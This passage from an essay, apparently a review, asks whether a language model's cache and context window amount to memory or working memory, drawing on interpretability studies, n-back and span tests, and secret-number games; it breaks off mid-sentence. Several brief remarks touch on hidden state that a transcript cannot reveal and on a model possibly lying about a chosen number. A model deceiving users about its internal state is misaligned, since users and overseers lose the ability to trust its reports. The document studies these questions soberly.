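They first tried a task designed to reward preparation. A two-layer model read a series of random numbers, each with a switch. It had to repeat the number if the switch was off, and add up a sine function of the previous ten numbers if it was on, which is too much to compute at the last moment. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, only slightly better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model had learned to compute each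 sine as soon as it read the number, even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about nine in ten of those sines were never needed.

In a more striking example, Wu and colleagues tested multiplication by padding five-digit numbers with extra zeros, which add nothing to the problem. An ordinary model did better with the longer padding and multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, while a myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%. The ordinary model probably used the positions of the zeros for intermediate work, so the cache would hold part of the calculation at those positions even though the text there is just identical, uninformative zeros.

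Ordinary language showed much less of this. Myopic training raised GPT-2's loss only from 3.28 to 3.40, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of having earlier tokens to read. For GPT-2, breadcrumbs explain most of what the cache supplies. The gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size in the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Today's leading models are far larger, and the trend suggests that they prepare more, but testing this directly would require training a second, myopic version of each.

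*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) repeated the comparison with tiny models trained on children's stories and found a much larger gap, 3.29 against 2.53. The myopic models still learned parts of speech and grammatical roles, so the gap came from something beyond simple syntax. In the same study's tests on Google's Gemma 2, however, the internal features most useful for guessing several tokens ahead tended to be those that mattered more for the next token. Being able to predict future words from a model's vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model was preparing them.

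How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar computed mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a network also carried information about much later tokens.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Rhyming poetry offers a test in ordinary language, because a writer may have to choose the last word of a line before the first. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts a 2025 report by Anthropic researchers that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ends the next line with "rabbit". The researchers found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the final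 word changed, but only if they did so at the line break. Across 25 other poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

This is close to what people who believe in hidden conclusions describe. The line break is the same token after every first line, but here its vectors contained a candidate for a word several tokens later. That choice can affect the end of the line only through the line break's keys and values or through the words the model writes in between.

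Attempts to find the same thing in open models have had mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes that word to appear and also shapes the preceding words to fit it. Qwen-3 14B met this standard over very short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" led it to write "an" instead of "a". But this happens within a single forward pass, so it doesn't involve storing a plan for later. When the Qwen models completed couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

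Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the line break in models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a linear fit could read information about the coming rhyme from the vectors there. Replacing those vectors with ones from a poem with a different rhyme switched up to 63% of the new lines to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models kept drawing on the last word of the first line and seem not to have used the information at the line break.

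Jacopin tested four smaller models, each with at most 2.6 billion weights, and replaced the line break's vectors in every layer. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Haiku result extends, not a refutation, because Haiku is far larger and the tools for finding features were different. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in open models of all sizes from 1 billion to 32 billion weights, because steering changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. This is compatible with Ma and Rui's findings if the steered information is located at the rhyming word itself.

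In all of these models, later tokens get the rhyme from cached keys and values, but the models differ in how far the cached material goes beyond the text. In most open models, it amounts to the sound of a word already in the text. In Haiku, and perhaps in Gemma-3-27B, the cache also holds a result that the model computed at the line break and later used.

### Unspoken words

Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for such results more generally. Its title refers to global workspace theory, a proposal in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The paper examines whether models have a small set of internal representations that many processes can use, but takes no position on whether models have experiences.

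The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the model's internal vectors. Strengthening a vector in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to output the word now or later. The strongest directions show which words the model is ready to output, whether or not it does.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. After the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also repeated the rhyme test. The model had been about to complete a couplet with "coming fight". When they swapped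 "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned word had influenced the word before it.

Some of the model's behavior does not depend on these representations. When the prompt contained a Spanish passage, replacing the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" made the model name the wrong language and pick a French author when asked for one who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The model evidently represents the language in more than one form, and a lens built around words the model could output detects only some of them. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

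Most of these experiments are weaker evidence about the cache than they may seem, because the researchers usually made the swap at every position at once, and the paper describes processes sharing information within a single forward pass. One experiment does separate earlier tokens from later ones. The researchers told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought, and added the direction for "lightning" only in the user's message. The model did not mention "lightning" until the point in its reply where it named the thought. Since the word was not in the text, the model must have got it from the cached entries for the user's message.

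The researchers also ran the same prompt with nothing added and made the model begin its reply by claiming to have detected a thought. They found by accident that its most likely choice was "elephant", which the lens had already shown at a comma in the user's message. This suggests that an untouched cache can contain a specific word that nobody wrote and that the model later uses, although the test of that idea relied on implanted words.

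### Information and causal role

As long as the key-value cache matches the text in the window, including any hidden reasoning trace, it adds no information except rounding differences, because the model can recompute it from that text. The "elephant" at the comma would return whenever the same model reread the same prompt. Likewise, the text and weights would already determine any secret number that existed only in the cache. In practice, though, a transcript without the weights does not show what the cache contains, and it would look the same if somebody had altered the cache.

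The other side is right that the cache plays a causal role. Within a reply, it carries the results of earlier computation to later tokens, and when experimenters change it, the output follows the changed cache rather than the text. If the software deletes the cache, it must repeat that computation before the model can continue. How much of the computation prepares conclusions in advance depends on the model and the task. There was little such preparation in GPT-2 on ordinary prose and a good deal in padded multiplication, and nobody has measured it in the largest current models.

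## What memory and working memory require, and what the context window supplies

The text in the context window carries state from one step of the decoding loop to the next. Having state is not enough to make something a working memory, since even a light with a push button has state. Engineers expect a memory to support certain operations, and psychologists expect working memory to do more than store things, so whether the window is a memory and whether it is a working memory are separate questions.

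### Writing, finding and replacing

A computer memory lets a program write an item, hold it, find it through some kind of address, read it, overwrite it and erase it. A register, a small store inside the processor, holds one number, and writing a new number replaces the old one. The worker using Turing's tape can go back and change any symbol. An append-only log, by contrast, accepts new entries only at the end. If a bank keeps its accounts this way and a clerk enters a payment of £50 instead of £15, the bank leaves the wrong entry in place and adds another to cancel the extra £35.

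| Operation | Register | Turing's tape | Append-only log | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Replaces the number | Changes a symbol | Adds an entry at the end | Adds a token at the end |
| Hold | While the power is on | Indefinitely | Indefinitely | While the program keeps and resends the text |
| Find | By the register's name | By moving along the tape | By number or date | By comparing a query with every key |
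| Read | One number | The few squares in view | One entry | A weighted mixture of entries |
| Overwrite | Yes | Yes | No | Not during decoding |
| Erase | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the context manager removes text |

A language model writes to its context window as one writes to a log, by adding text to the end. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares language models with production systems, which are sets of rules for rewriting strings of symbols. A production rule can have the form XYZ → XWZ, which replaces Y with W and leaves the rest alone. A language model's rule is X → XY, where X is the prompt and Y the continuation, so the prompt stays unchanged.

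Suppose Nadia sends a fourth message: "I bought an aloe instead. Please redo the label." The window now contains "snake plant" in two earlier replies and "aloe" in one message. A program with a register for the plant's name would have replaced the old name. The window keeps both names, and the model has to work out from the wording and the order which one still applies.

For reading, the window is less like a log, because attention returns a weighted mixture of entries and never fetches a single one by its number. If the entry that the query should find scores Δ higher than each of K competitors, the attention formula gives it a weight of

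1 / (1 + K e^(−Δ)).

"Aloe" gets only 58% of the weight when there are two competing mentions of the snake plant and its lead is Δ = 1. A lead of 4 raises this to 96%, but with 300 outdated entries, that lead gives the right entry only 15%. These figures describe one lookup among many, and other lookups or later layers can compensate. Models also build each token's position into the queries and keys, so a lookup can give more weight to recent tokens or tokens at a certain distance.

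Unlike decoding, the context manager can delete the messages about the snake plant or replace them with a corrected summary. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep stored state for a long time, adds operations to the usual list, including checking an item before storing it, auditing how the agent used it, and rolling it back. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works for the survey and found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving state than to correcting or removing it. Deletion can also miss copies: if a program deletes Nadia's first message but keeps a summary that mentions her name, the model can still read the name.

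### What psychologists mean by working memory

In 1974 the British psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that working memory consists of two short-term stores, one for speech and one for visual material, and a "central executive" that directs attention. The American psychologist Nelson Cowan instead describes working memory as the part of long-term memory that is currently active, with a focus of attention that holds about four items. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues draw on both accounts to define working memory as a system with limited capacity that selects, maintains and transforms information for the task at hand.

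Adding 386 and 247 mentally involves all of these features. A person can hold only a few digits at once (limited capacity) and will lose them without repeating or attending to them (active maintenance). The person must also combine the 6 and the 7 (manipulation). Once they have the 3 and the carry, they can let go of the 6 and the 7, which requires control over what to keep.

The context window has a limited capacity, but it fills more like a sheet of paper than like human working memory. In principle, the thousandth line is as easy to store as the first, and nothing has to be removed until the page is full. People reach the limit of their working memory within the length of a telephone number, and the items they are holding interfere with one another well before that.

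Active maintenance has no real counterpart in the context window. In people, neuroscientists link it to sustained activity in groups of neurons, and information fades without it. Text in the window doesn't fade, so the model doesn't have to do anything to preserve it. This could mean either that the window fails this criterion or that it makes maintenance unnecessary.

The model manipulates the context window's contents in the forward pass, and the decoding loop can write a result, such as the carry in an addition, into the text. The window does not manipulate anything itself, so it can only be part of a system that manipulates information.

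The context manager mostly controls what stays in the window, although some systems also give the model tools for deleting text. Attention selects what to use at each step, but a token it doesn't select stays in the window and can interfere later, whereas a person who has dropped a number from working memory no longer has to ignore it.

### A workspace or a passive buffer

Many writers on agents call the context window working memory. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) maps Baddeley's model onto a language agent, with the language model as the central executive and the context window as the buffer. Hu and colleagues disagree, calling the standard window a "passive, read-only buffer" because the language model has no explicit way to select, sustain or transform its contents. They reserve the term "working memory" for mechanisms that actively manage the context during a task, for example by condensing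 a finished subtask into a summary.

Calling the context window "read-only" is accurate for a single forward pass, which can't change the text it reads, but too strong for the decoding loop. A model that writes out the carry and then reads it is using the window as a place to work, even though it can't erase anything. Calling the window "passive" is fair, but Baddeley's stores are fairly passive too, and the executive is the active part of his model. The disagreement is therefore largely about which part of the system the term "working memory" should cover.

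Sumers and colleagues say that methods which get a model to write out intermediate reasoning use its context as "a form of working memory". Their own framework defines working memory more broadly, as a data structure that lasts from one call to the next. The program builds each prompt from part of this structure and stores the results of each call in it. For Nadia's chat, the structure might hold "name: Nadia" and "plant: snake plant". After her fourth message, the program would overwrite the second entry with "aloe", and the next prompt would contain only the current plant. This working memory has the overwrite operation that the context window lacks, but it is part of the larger system and lies outside the window.

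Another idea from psychology may fit the window better. *Memory in the Loop* cites Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch, who proposed in 1995 that experts extend their working memory by storing information in long-term memory in a form they can retrieve very quickly. The paper uses this idea to argue for fast storage outside the window, but the window itself also works somewhat like this. It is a large store that the model searches with cues, and only what the model retrieves takes part in the current computation. On this view, the contents of the model's internal vectors at the current position are the closest thing to the few items a person has in mind. Crowding may occur in those vectors, and researchers can check this by combining behavioural tests with measurements inside the model.

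### The n-back task

In the n-back task, a person sees one letter at a time and decides whether it matches the letter n places earlier. Here is a short example with n = 2:

| Letter | B | F | B | K | F | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter two places earlier | none | none | B | F | B | K |
| Match? | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The second F is a lure. It repeats a recent letter, but the earlier F was three places back, so the right answer is "no". To do the task, a person has to remember the last two letters in order, compare the new letter with the older of the two, and then drop that older letter. The task thus tests updating as well as storage. People usually get much worse at it when n reaches 3.

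In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) gave this task to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. For each n from 1 to 3, they used 50 sequences of 24 letters, with eight matches per sequence. They scored the answers with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells matches from non-matches and is zero for guessing. At n = 3, the model's d′ fell to about 1, the score they had chosen to mark the limit of capacity. They concluded that its working memory capacity was about three, similar to people's.

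This result is mainly of historical interest, because a low score can also mean that the model didn't understand the task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) tested this by having models name the earlier letter they were comparing the new one with. When told to compare each new letter with the one two places back, Qwen 1.5 14B consistently named the letter one place back. We would say a person who did this had misunderstood the instructions.

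Gemma 2 27B began correctly but switched to the 1-back task by about halfway through the sequence. When Hu and Lewis filled the history with 1-back answers, the model became more likely to give 1-back answers afterwards. Its own mistakes, which the decoding loop had added to the text, evidently contributed to the switch.

Llama 3.1 70B gave the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 93% at 3-back. At 10-back, given worked examples of every version from 1-back to 10-back, it was right 72% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing among the 20 possible letters. Three is therefore not a general limit for language models, although accuracy fell as n grew.

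In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang trained small transformers on the n-back task. During training, attention gradually concentrated on the letter n places back. But the attention weights were more spread out when n was larger, and Gong and Zhang suggested that this might cause the decline.

### Storing is easier than controlling

Psychologists often prefer other tests to the n-back task. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a wider set of tests to six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. In a digit span test, the model repeats a list of digits, forwards or backwards. In an operation span test, it remembers numbers while checking equations, and in a reading span test it remembers words while judging sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with approximate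 human scores from earlier research.

| Test | People | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back | 91 | 68–89 |
| 3-back | 75 | 67–85 |
| Operation span | 53 | 92–99 |
| Reading span | 48 | 66–98 |
| 50 digits forwards | 0 | 99–100 |
| 15 digits backwards | 0 | 0–83 |
| Card sorting | 77 | 12–32 |
| Flanker task, conflicting letters | 93–96 | 40–60 |

The models did better than people on most of the memory tests, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A person hears each digit once and must remember it, while the model can still read all fifty digits as it writes its answer. Forward span therefore tests copying in the model, and the model's near-perfect scores confirm that the window holds text exactly and that attention can find the next item in a list.

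Asking for the digits in reverse order is more informative, because scores fall even though the digits remain just as visible. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same pattern in 15 leading models, which were nearly perfect at repeating digits in order but did far worse in reverse. The difficulty must be in manipulating the digits, since the models had no trouble storing them.

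The tasks in the last two rows of the table test control. In the card-sorting task, each card differs in the number, colour and shape of its symbols. The player is told only "right" or "wrong" and has to work out which of these features to sort by. After 10 to 15 cards, the rule changes without warning. Picking one of the three rules at random would give a score of about 33%, so most models did no better than guessing. Detailed advice on strategy raised the best score to 52%, well below the human average.

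In the flanker task, the model has to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore its neighbours. For example, it might have to say "yes" for C and "no" for B, and then be given "B B C B B". The models were right about half the time, because the surrounding letters influenced their answers. Storage can't be the problem, since the string has only five letters and all of them are in view.

Writing out a reasoning trace helped with the flanker task, raising Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the conflicting strings from 47% to 91%, though the traces ran to hundreds of tokens for a decision that takes a person about half a second. It helped little with card sorting, where some traces included made-up cards or reached a limit of 30,000 tokens without an answer.

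These are fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and de Langis and colleagues ran the larger ones with compressed weights, so the low scores may no longer apply to leading models. The tests do show that a language model's ability to store information need not match its ability to control how that information is used. People with a larger working memory tend to do better on tests of control, but de Langis and colleagues found no such link across these models.

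### When the answer is still in the prompt

A serious objection to calling any of this working memory is that a person doing the n-back task has to remember the letters, while the model has the whole list in its context window. A person with the same list on paper would rarely be wrong. According to this objection, a model that still gives wrong answers must be bad at counting or at following instructions, and the test doesn't measure memory.

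The objection is right that the window has lost nothing, and a transformer can use the list perfectly. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, trained a two-layer transformer to solve working memory tasks without error. But the far larger pretrained language models they tested made errors like those of people. The models did worse as they had to keep track of more items, and recent items biased their answers.

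Xiong and colleagues traced this to how the models represent the items. The models mix several items in their internal vectors and then have to suppress the irrelevant ones, rather than copying the required item cleanly from the text. Performance improved when the researchers weakened the information about the items' content.

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) examined where the errors arise in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. The prompt included three solved sequences, and the correct answer appeared beside every earlier letter, so a model couldn't be misled by its own mistakes. The models still got worse as n grew, with the median d′ falling from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.52 at n = 6. At n = 2, they wrongly accepted 79% of lures that were one place off, but only 4% of other non-matches.

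Two explanations predict errors of this kind. Attention might be too imprecise to separate the right letter from its neighbours, as Gong and Zhang had proposed, or it might select the right letter while other letters interfere with the decision. Gong looked at the cases in which a model missed a true match. In the parts of the model that mattered most for the task, attention was on the right line in 84% to 93% of these misses, depending on n. In roughly half of all misses, attention in those parts was on the right letter, but their output already favoured the wrong answer. In about another third, their output favoured the right answer, but later layers did not preserve it.

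When there was a lure, attention usually went to it, which fits a search by content, since that is where the matching letter is. Rejecting the lure requires information about how far back it was, and the models' internal vectors contained that information. At n = 2, the models' own answers separated matches from lures only slightly better than chance, but a linear fit to the vectors separated them almost perfectly and identified 95% of the lures that the models had wrongly accepted. As in the taxi experiment, an observer could extract information that the models hardly used in their output.

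Gong then tried to repair each supposed fault. Sharpening the attention raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letter stood at each earlier place, except the correct place, raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n. It raised the 3-back score of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 1.60 to 3.38, above the model's normal 2-back score of 2.42. Removing an equally large but random part of the vectors changed little. The targeted removal works only as an experiment, because someone has to tell the program which letter is correct.

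A simple formula shows why interference matters so much:

d′ = (s + b) / √(v + u).

Here s is the signal from the correct comparison, b is the bias that lures add (a negative number), v is the variation that other letters cause, and u is all other noise. Removing half of the other letters' content halves b and divides v by four. With s = 2, b = −0.5, v = 1 and u = 0.44, this raises d′ from 1.25 to about 2.1. Sharpening one lookup removes only the small amount of unwanted content it contributes, and the rest still arrives by other routes.

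A small transformer trained for the task avoids the problem. Its first layer can copy the letter from n places back to the current position, and the next layer can compare the two letters. In Gong's experiments, two-layer models had a d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every n, with no decline as n increased. Imprecise attention matters only in single-layer models, and even there it didn't predict which models would do badly. These results revise Gong and Zhang's earlier explanation.

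The objection is right about storage, but the errors may still be related to working memory. Several theories in psychology hold that people's errors arise in a similar way, when items that are still available compete at the moment of use. If those theories are correct, the comparison isn't ruled out just because the list stays visible. But psychologists still dispute them, and similar errors alone don't prove a similar mechanism. Gong's detailed evidence also comes from one type of task and from models with at most 14 billion weights.

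### Old values that get in the way

Few users ask a model to do an n-back task, but many give it text in which facts change. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 on discharge. A model asked for the latest reading should answer 125, but the two earlier readings can cause what psychologists call proactive interference, in which older information makes newer information harder to recall.

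The test used up to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", and gave each a series of values in mixed order. The models then had to report the last value in each category. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. At first, most errors were earlier values from the right category. Under the heaviest loads, the models also produced values that had never appeared.

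More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length fixed. The model always read the updates for all 46 categories, and only the number of categories it had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when reporting two categories and scored below 5% when reporting all 46. Input length alone can't explain this drop, though reporting 46 values also requires a longer answer.

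They then added an instruction late in the series telling the models to forget earlier values, such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art". This improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates. Errors began to cluster around the instruction, with models often choosing values from just before it. The instruction adds text to the context window but does not remove the old values.

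Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant gave invented answers, and the user then announced a new task. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. The model seems to have treated the earlier text as part of a completed task. But the reset reduces the influence of all the earlier text, including anything the user might still need, and accuracy still fell as updates accumulated.

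In the experiments on people that Wang and Sun cite, interference levels off, apparently because people detach outdated values as new ones arrive. The models showed no such plateau, and Wang and Sun concluded that this weakness is inherent in transformers. That conclusion is too strong, because two-layer transformers can do well on n-back and results from newer models also count against it.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026) extended the test to 39 models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* and asked for the first value as well as the last. Both questions used the same text, so any difference in accuracy had to come from which value the model had to retrieve. The table gives the average accuracy.

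| Values per category | First value | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 300 | 25% | 3% |

With 300 values in each of 46 categories, the text had 13,800 lines, and its length probably contributed to both declines. But accuracy fell more for the last value in every model, the reverse of the usual finding in people. More than half of the errors on the last value were earlier values from the same category, and only 0.2% were values that appeared nowhere in the text. The models mostly confused values they had read or gave no value.

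The averages hide large differences between models. Chattaraj and Raj combined the results for each model into a score with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 186 on first values but only 22 on last values. GPT-5 scored about twice as high on first values as on last ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 on first values and 170 on last values, so by late 2025 at least one general-purpose model had largely overcome whatever limits most of the others.

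Neither study found that models with longer windows resisted interference better. The number of weights predicted accuracy on last values in Wang and Sun's study but not in Chattaraj and Raj's, which included more models that use only some of their weights for each token.

For Nadia's request, with one aloe and two mentions of a snake plant, a current model would almost certainly get the label right. The risk of error is greater for a coding assistant whose window contains twenty versions of the same file, or a medical assistant with a day of readings. Such a model may not use the latest version or reading, even though it is in the window. If a program overwrites the outdated entries before it builds the prompt, the model doesn't have to rely on attention to pick out the current ones.

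## Holding a secret number or word that was never written down

A language model doing the n-back task can read every letter it needs in the prompt. When a user says "Think of a number between 1 and 10, but don't tell me," the prompt contains no such number to read. A person who plays along makes a hidden commitment, a fixed choice that governs later answers without being written in the text. A chatbot will usually reply that it has thought of a number too.

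In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a simple way to check such a reply. Suppose a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, which has to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The user gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. This would be hard to explain if it had settled on one object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as keeping all the remaining objects "in superposition", with each answer ruling some out. They are describing the model's behaviour and leave open whether it represents the objects internally.

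The check is more informative when the chatbot names different objects. If it names the same object every time, it may have chosen that object early on, or the object may be by far the most probable answer to the final question.

### Where the choice happens

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the argument stricter. He showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". Every run then has the same text in its window and is therefore in the same state. If one run later answers 3 and another answers 7, the difference must have arisen after that point, when the software sampled the final answer. Treating the later answer as evidence of an earlier choice is a mistake Shkolnikov calls "deferred commitment".

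His argument rules out a secret that differs between runs with the same text, but not one that is the same in every run, since a model could work out the same number from the prompt each time. Models can settle on an answer before they write it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures a model's preference among a few possible answers from its internal vectors. In eight cases that ended in a wrong answer, the preference had settled on that answer an average of 19 tokens before the model wrote it.

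Shkolnikov's two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, showed no such shared number, and their answers were spread over all ten options. They did not settle on a secret without writing it, but they could keep to one that was in the text. When the prompt stated the choice ("Your secret choice for this game is index 8"), they gave it about 99.9% of their answer probability. When Shkolnikov had the software draw a choice at random and put it into the history, they followed it in about 99% of cases.

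### Consistent answers without a secret

A player with no secret can still avoid contradictions by making sure at least one candidate fits all the answers so far. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with a version of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to pick a noun from a list of 80 to 100 and loses only if it contradicts itself. Gemini 2.0 Pro stayed consistent in 95.5% of games, and Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in the same family, did so in 82.5%. These high scores don't show that either model ever had a particular noun in mind.

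Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, looked for changes in a model's secret choice that its answers don't reveal. A model could switch from a polar bear to a panda, for example, while giving only answers that are true of both. In their game, the model had to choose one of ten numbers or objects. After each answer, they copied the conversation, asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, and then continued the original without that question.

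When the secret was a number, GPT-4o's reported choice changed on 43% of turns, DeepSeek-V3.1's on 38% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on every turn. When it was an object, the rates were 23%, 38% and 12%, respectively. Random sampling can't explain much of this, because Luo and colleagues ran these models at temperature zero. Letting the models reason first did not reliably help, and it raised DeepSeek's rate for numbers to 54%.

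Luo and colleagues interpret the changes as drift in the model's belief about its target. Shkolnikov objects that each question gives the model a longer text to work from, so its answer can change even if it never had a belief about the target. In his tests, repeated questions produced similar changes when the text did not state a choice and almost none when it did. His interpretation needs fewer assumptions, but under either one, the object the model names to a user at the end of the game may not be the one it would have named near the beginning.

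Training can reduce the problem. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its probabilities close to those it gave when first asked, and the rate at which it changed its answer fell from 37% to 14%. They gave the model no place to store its choice, so it must have learned to derive a steadier answer from the conversation.

### Adding up the "yes" answers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, test for a hidden number without asking the model to reveal it. Suppose a player chooses a number x from 1 to n before hearing any question, and then answers honestly. Asked "Is it i?", the player says "yes" exactly when x = i. So

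P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to n) = P(x = 1) + P(x = 2) + … + P(x = n) = 1.

This holds whatever the player's habits are. Someone who picks evenly from ten numbers says "yes" to each a tenth of the time, so the ten rates add up to 1. The rates also add up to 1 for someone who always picks seven, because they say "yes" to seven every time and never to the others.

Each trial by Huang and colleagues consists of an instruction to think of a number, a standard acknowledgement that the model has done so, and one question about a specific number. They ran 200 separate trials for each number from 1 to 10 and added up the ten proportions of "yes" answers. Eleven of the 17 models had totals below 0.05. The table shows some of the results.

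| Model | Total of "yes" proportions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0.03 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

A total of zero means that the model said it had thought of a number and then denied all ten. In principle, it could have chosen one and lied. Huang and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that "no" is the most probable reply to any particular guess, because a guess among ten numbers is usually wrong. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also fell short, but the script supplied their acknowledgement that they had thought of a number, so they had no earlier reasoning trace in which to write one down.

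A total close to 1 does not prove that a model has chosen a number. A program that said "yes" to each of ten questions with a probability of one in ten would also score 1 without choosing anything. The August version of GPT-4o also had totals that varied widely with the range: 0 for two numbers, 2.18 for three, 1.6 for five and 0.08 for twenty. With three numbers, it must often have been ready to say "yes" to more than one, so its good score with ten may be partly luck.

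At a low temperature of 0.1, though, the same model looks much more like a player with a number in mind. It said "yes" to seven in 89.5% of trials, to six in 8.5%, to eight in 0.5% and never to the rest, for a total of 0.985. Huang and colleagues treat the preference for seven as a habit learned from people, who also pick seven more often than other numbers, and conclude that decoding settings don't change the overall finding. But a player can choose a number by habit, and someone who picks seven in every game still has a secret number by their formula.

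To tell the two apart, we would have to ask separate copies of the same conversation other questions about the number, such as whether it is odd and whether it is greater than five. If the answers all fitted seven, the model would be acting as if it had chosen seven. If one copy agreed that the number was seven and another that it was even, the answers would not come from a single choice. Huang and colleagues asked only about individual numbers in this game, so their results fit both possibilities.

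### Contradictions with the target in view

The second game is a long version of twenty questions. The model is asked to think of an object and answers up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant or harder than a brick. It fails as soon as no object on a list of 60 fits all its answers, for example if it answers that its object is heavier than an elephant and later that it is lighter than a cat. GPT-4o mini failed all 200 games, and the August version of GPT-4o passed 13.5% of them.

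Huang and colleagues then made the task easier for GPT-4o. In one version, they stated the target object at every step, so the model no longer had to hold anything that wasn't written down. In another, they supplied the correct order of the objects by weight, volume and other properties.

| Help given to GPT-4o | Games without a contradiction |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Correct rankings | 3% |
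| Target stated at every step | 21% |
| Both | 27.5% |

They conclude that the main obstacle is the lack of a stable hidden object. The table doesn't support this. With the target in plain view, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 79% of games, compared with 86.5% without it, so a missing secret can't account for most of the failures. Over 250 questions, even a small error rate makes a contradiction likely. If the risk were the same for every answer, 0.8% per answer would give a pass rate of 13.5%, and 0.6% would give about 21%. Ordinary mistakes in comparing objects could easily be that frequent.

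The third task is a magic trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, repeat them to make a row of eight, and follow a series of instructions for moving and removing numbers. One instruction is to set the first number aside. At that point the last number in the row always equals it, and the later steps remove every number except that last one. The model then has to name the remaining number and the one it set aside, and it passes if they match.

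Most models passed less than 6% of the time when they had to answer directly, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, passed 26%. DeepSeek-R1, which could write out its reasoning, passed all 150 trials. The difference shows how much writing helps, but the test is poor evidence about whether a model can hold a secret. A model could pass without following the trick by saying "seven" twice, and 68.5% of o4-mini's successes involved a seven. A model that had four numbers in mind could still fail, because it would also have to rearrange them silently through about ten steps.

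### A theorem about Hangman

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in those that occur in the word. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that a chatbot can't do the host's job properly if it has only the visible conversation to go on. They define four things:

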